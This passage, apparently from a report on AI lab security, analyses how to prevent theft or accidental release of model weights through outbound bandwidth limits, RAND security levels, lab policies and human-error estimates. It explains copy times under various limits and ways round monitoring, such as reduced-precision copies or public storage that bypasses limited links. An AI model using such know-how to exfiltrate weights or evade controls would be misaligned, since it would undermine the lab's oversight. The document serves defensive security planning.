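*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) gives the basic argument for limiting outbound data: if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes from it. The time needed to copy a model is its size divided by the permitted rate. For a model of 1 terabyte, or 1,000,000 megabytes:

At 1 gigabyte a second: 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes

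At 1 megabyte a second: 1,000,000 seconds, or 11.6 days

Staff are unlikely to notice and stop a transfer within 17 minutes, but they have a good chance of doing so within 11.6 days. However, RAND advises laboratories to assume that a model's effective size is at most a tenth of its actual size, because a thief could store each number less precisely, or take only part of the model, and still have something useful.

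| Outbound limit | Time to copy 1 terabyte | Time to copy 100 gigabytes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabyte a second | 17 minutes | 1.7 minutes |
| 1 megabyte a second | 11.6 days | 1.2 days |
| 50 gigabytes a year | 20 years | 2 years |
| 400 kilobytes an hour | 285 years | 29 years |

At 1 megabyte a second, about 86 gigabytes could leave between daily traffic checks. That is 9% of the full terabyte of weights but most of the smaller version, so the laboratory would need hourly checks or a lower limit.

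The limit of 50 gigabytes a year follows RAND's example of 5% of the model's size. It allows about 1,600 bytes a second, or roughly 260 words of uncompressed English text. That might be enough for a small test cluster but is far too little for a public chatbot. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* suggests a way to send less data, in which the strongest model gives a few bits of guidance to a weaker one that writes the full answer. RAND's experts were divided over whether such limits could work without severely restricting legitimate use.

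An engineer who raises a software limit for an urgent transfer may also forget to restore it. Thiergart and colleagues therefore want hardware to enforce the limit, and would move larger files between sites on encrypted physical media. Somebody could lose a drive, but the finder couldn't read it without the key.

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) describes a complementary rule that lets a message leave the server running the model only if it answers an incoming request. The rule would block an accidental upload from that server because the upload would have no matching request.

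Limiting the traffic that leaves the laboratory's network doesn't help if an engineer makes the cloud storage holding the weights public. Strangers, possibly many at once, could then download the file directly from the provider over the provider's own connection, and the laboratory's monitors on the limited link would show nothing unusual. To prevent this, the laboratory has to keep weights in storage that has no public address, so that every path out passes through the limit.

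### RAND's levels and the laboratories' rules

RAND defines five security levels by the attackers each should stop. Each level includes the measures below it.

| Level | Attackers | Examples of measures for weights |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Encrypt weights as far as possible and log access |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | Keep weights on servers, put keys in a key management system, and prevent or search for improper copies |
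| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Have several people approve each full copy, and let at most 20 people make copies |
| SL4 | Most operations by leading state agencies | Limit output in hardware and use confidential computing |
| SL5 | The highest-priority operations of the most capable states | Keep weights on an isolated network or in specialised hardware that can't output them |

RAND's security levels address mistakes, although they do not measure how well a laboratory tolerates them. RAND acknowledges that "a large portion of insider risk results from nonmalicious insiders". SL2 includes training on configuration errors and continuous monitoring of critical settings. At SL3, two people must approve updates to sensitive code, and software enforces security rules wherever possible. Staff also compare running systems with an approved version, which RAND considers useful even if a difference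 is "a simple mistake". SL4 adds a program that continually tries to send data out of the protected network, similar to the connection test for a sandbox.

RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (July 2026) extends RAND's approach to cover research methods and know-how, and is the more relevant framework for accidents like the Claude Code release. Such knowledge is spread across code, documents and people, and someone can reveal part of it in a short conversation, so limiting outbound data protects it much less than it protects weights.

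Thiergart and colleagues' standard, a preliminary draft from March 2026, turns RAND's highest security level into detailed requirements. It reproduces government guidance that covers both intentional and unintentional release of data, but most of its own additions concern state attackers. The standard requires two encryption devices from different suppliers on each link between sites. A drawback is that using a wider variety of equipment can add complexity and lead to mistakes, according to the same government guidance.

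The laboratories' own frameworks focus on theft. In version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026), Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its existing protections. For models that could replace scarce weapons expertise or automate AI research, it recommends security roughly equal to SL4 across the industry, but does not commit to following the industry-wide recommendations on its own. Anthropic also plans to keep central logs of all critical development work and use AI to search them for security threats. Those logs could help staff find an accidental copy if they record where each copy goes.

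OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists encryption, approval by several people, detailed logging, rate-limited access to model parameters, and default restrictions on outbound traffic where models run. Its stated aim is to prevent "unauthorized access, disclosure, or compromise", which is broad enough to include an accidental release. Regular scans and outside audits could also find a public folder, but the list has no measure specifically for configuration errors. When OpenAI (2026) published the new framework in May, it described its older Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach. By August it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

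### Removing transfers or checking them

The imaginary laboratory's HEART estimate was 0.013 errors per transfer of weights. If its engineers make 100 transfers a year, the laboratory should expect:

100 × 0.013 = 1.3 errors a year

Most of these errors would not expose the weights to outsiders. If one in 50 did, which is another illustrative assumption, the laboratory would have about 0.026 exposures a year, or one every 38 years. Ten such laboratories would together have one about every four years.

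The 0.013 figure already includes some benefit from the person who authorises each transfer. The laboratory could add another reviewer, who would miss 55% of errors if highly dependent on the engineer and 10% if independent. It could also remove most of the transfers by running most evaluations on a cluster that already holds the weights and letting each sandbox call the model through an API.

| Arrangement | Transfers per year | Expected errors per year |
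|---|---|---|
| Present arrangement | 100 | 1.3 |
| Extra reviewer, highly dependent | 100 | 0.7 |
| Extra reviewer, independent | 100 | 0.13 |
| Most transfers removed | 10 | 0.13 |
| Most transfers removed and an independent reviewer | 10 | 0.013 |

Removing 90 transfers reduces expected errors as much as adding an excellent independent reviewer, and it doesn't depend on a reviewer staying alert. The benefit might be somewhat smaller, because engineers who rarely move weights get less practice. If HEART's condition for inexperience applied at full strength instead of half, the human error probability would rise to 0.02 and ten transfers would produce 0.2 errors, still less than a third of the errors that would remain with the dependent reviewer.

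Each transfer also creates a copy that somebody has to delete. If engineers work without a checklist and forget this step 1% of the time, 100 transfers a year will leave an average of one stray copy a year, and the copies will accumulate until somebody searches for them. Ten transfers a year would leave one every ten years. A shared cluster needs its own access rules, which staff will sometimes get wrong, but an error that opens only the API lets unauthorized people use the model but doesn't expose the weights file.

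The laboratory still has to check the storage that holds its remaining copies. A program outside the network can check for a public folder by trying to download the weights every day without a password. This test would not have found Microsoft's token, because only someone with the link could use it. Staff would also need a list of every active token and what it opens, and a system that refuses to issue tokens lasting more than a few days.
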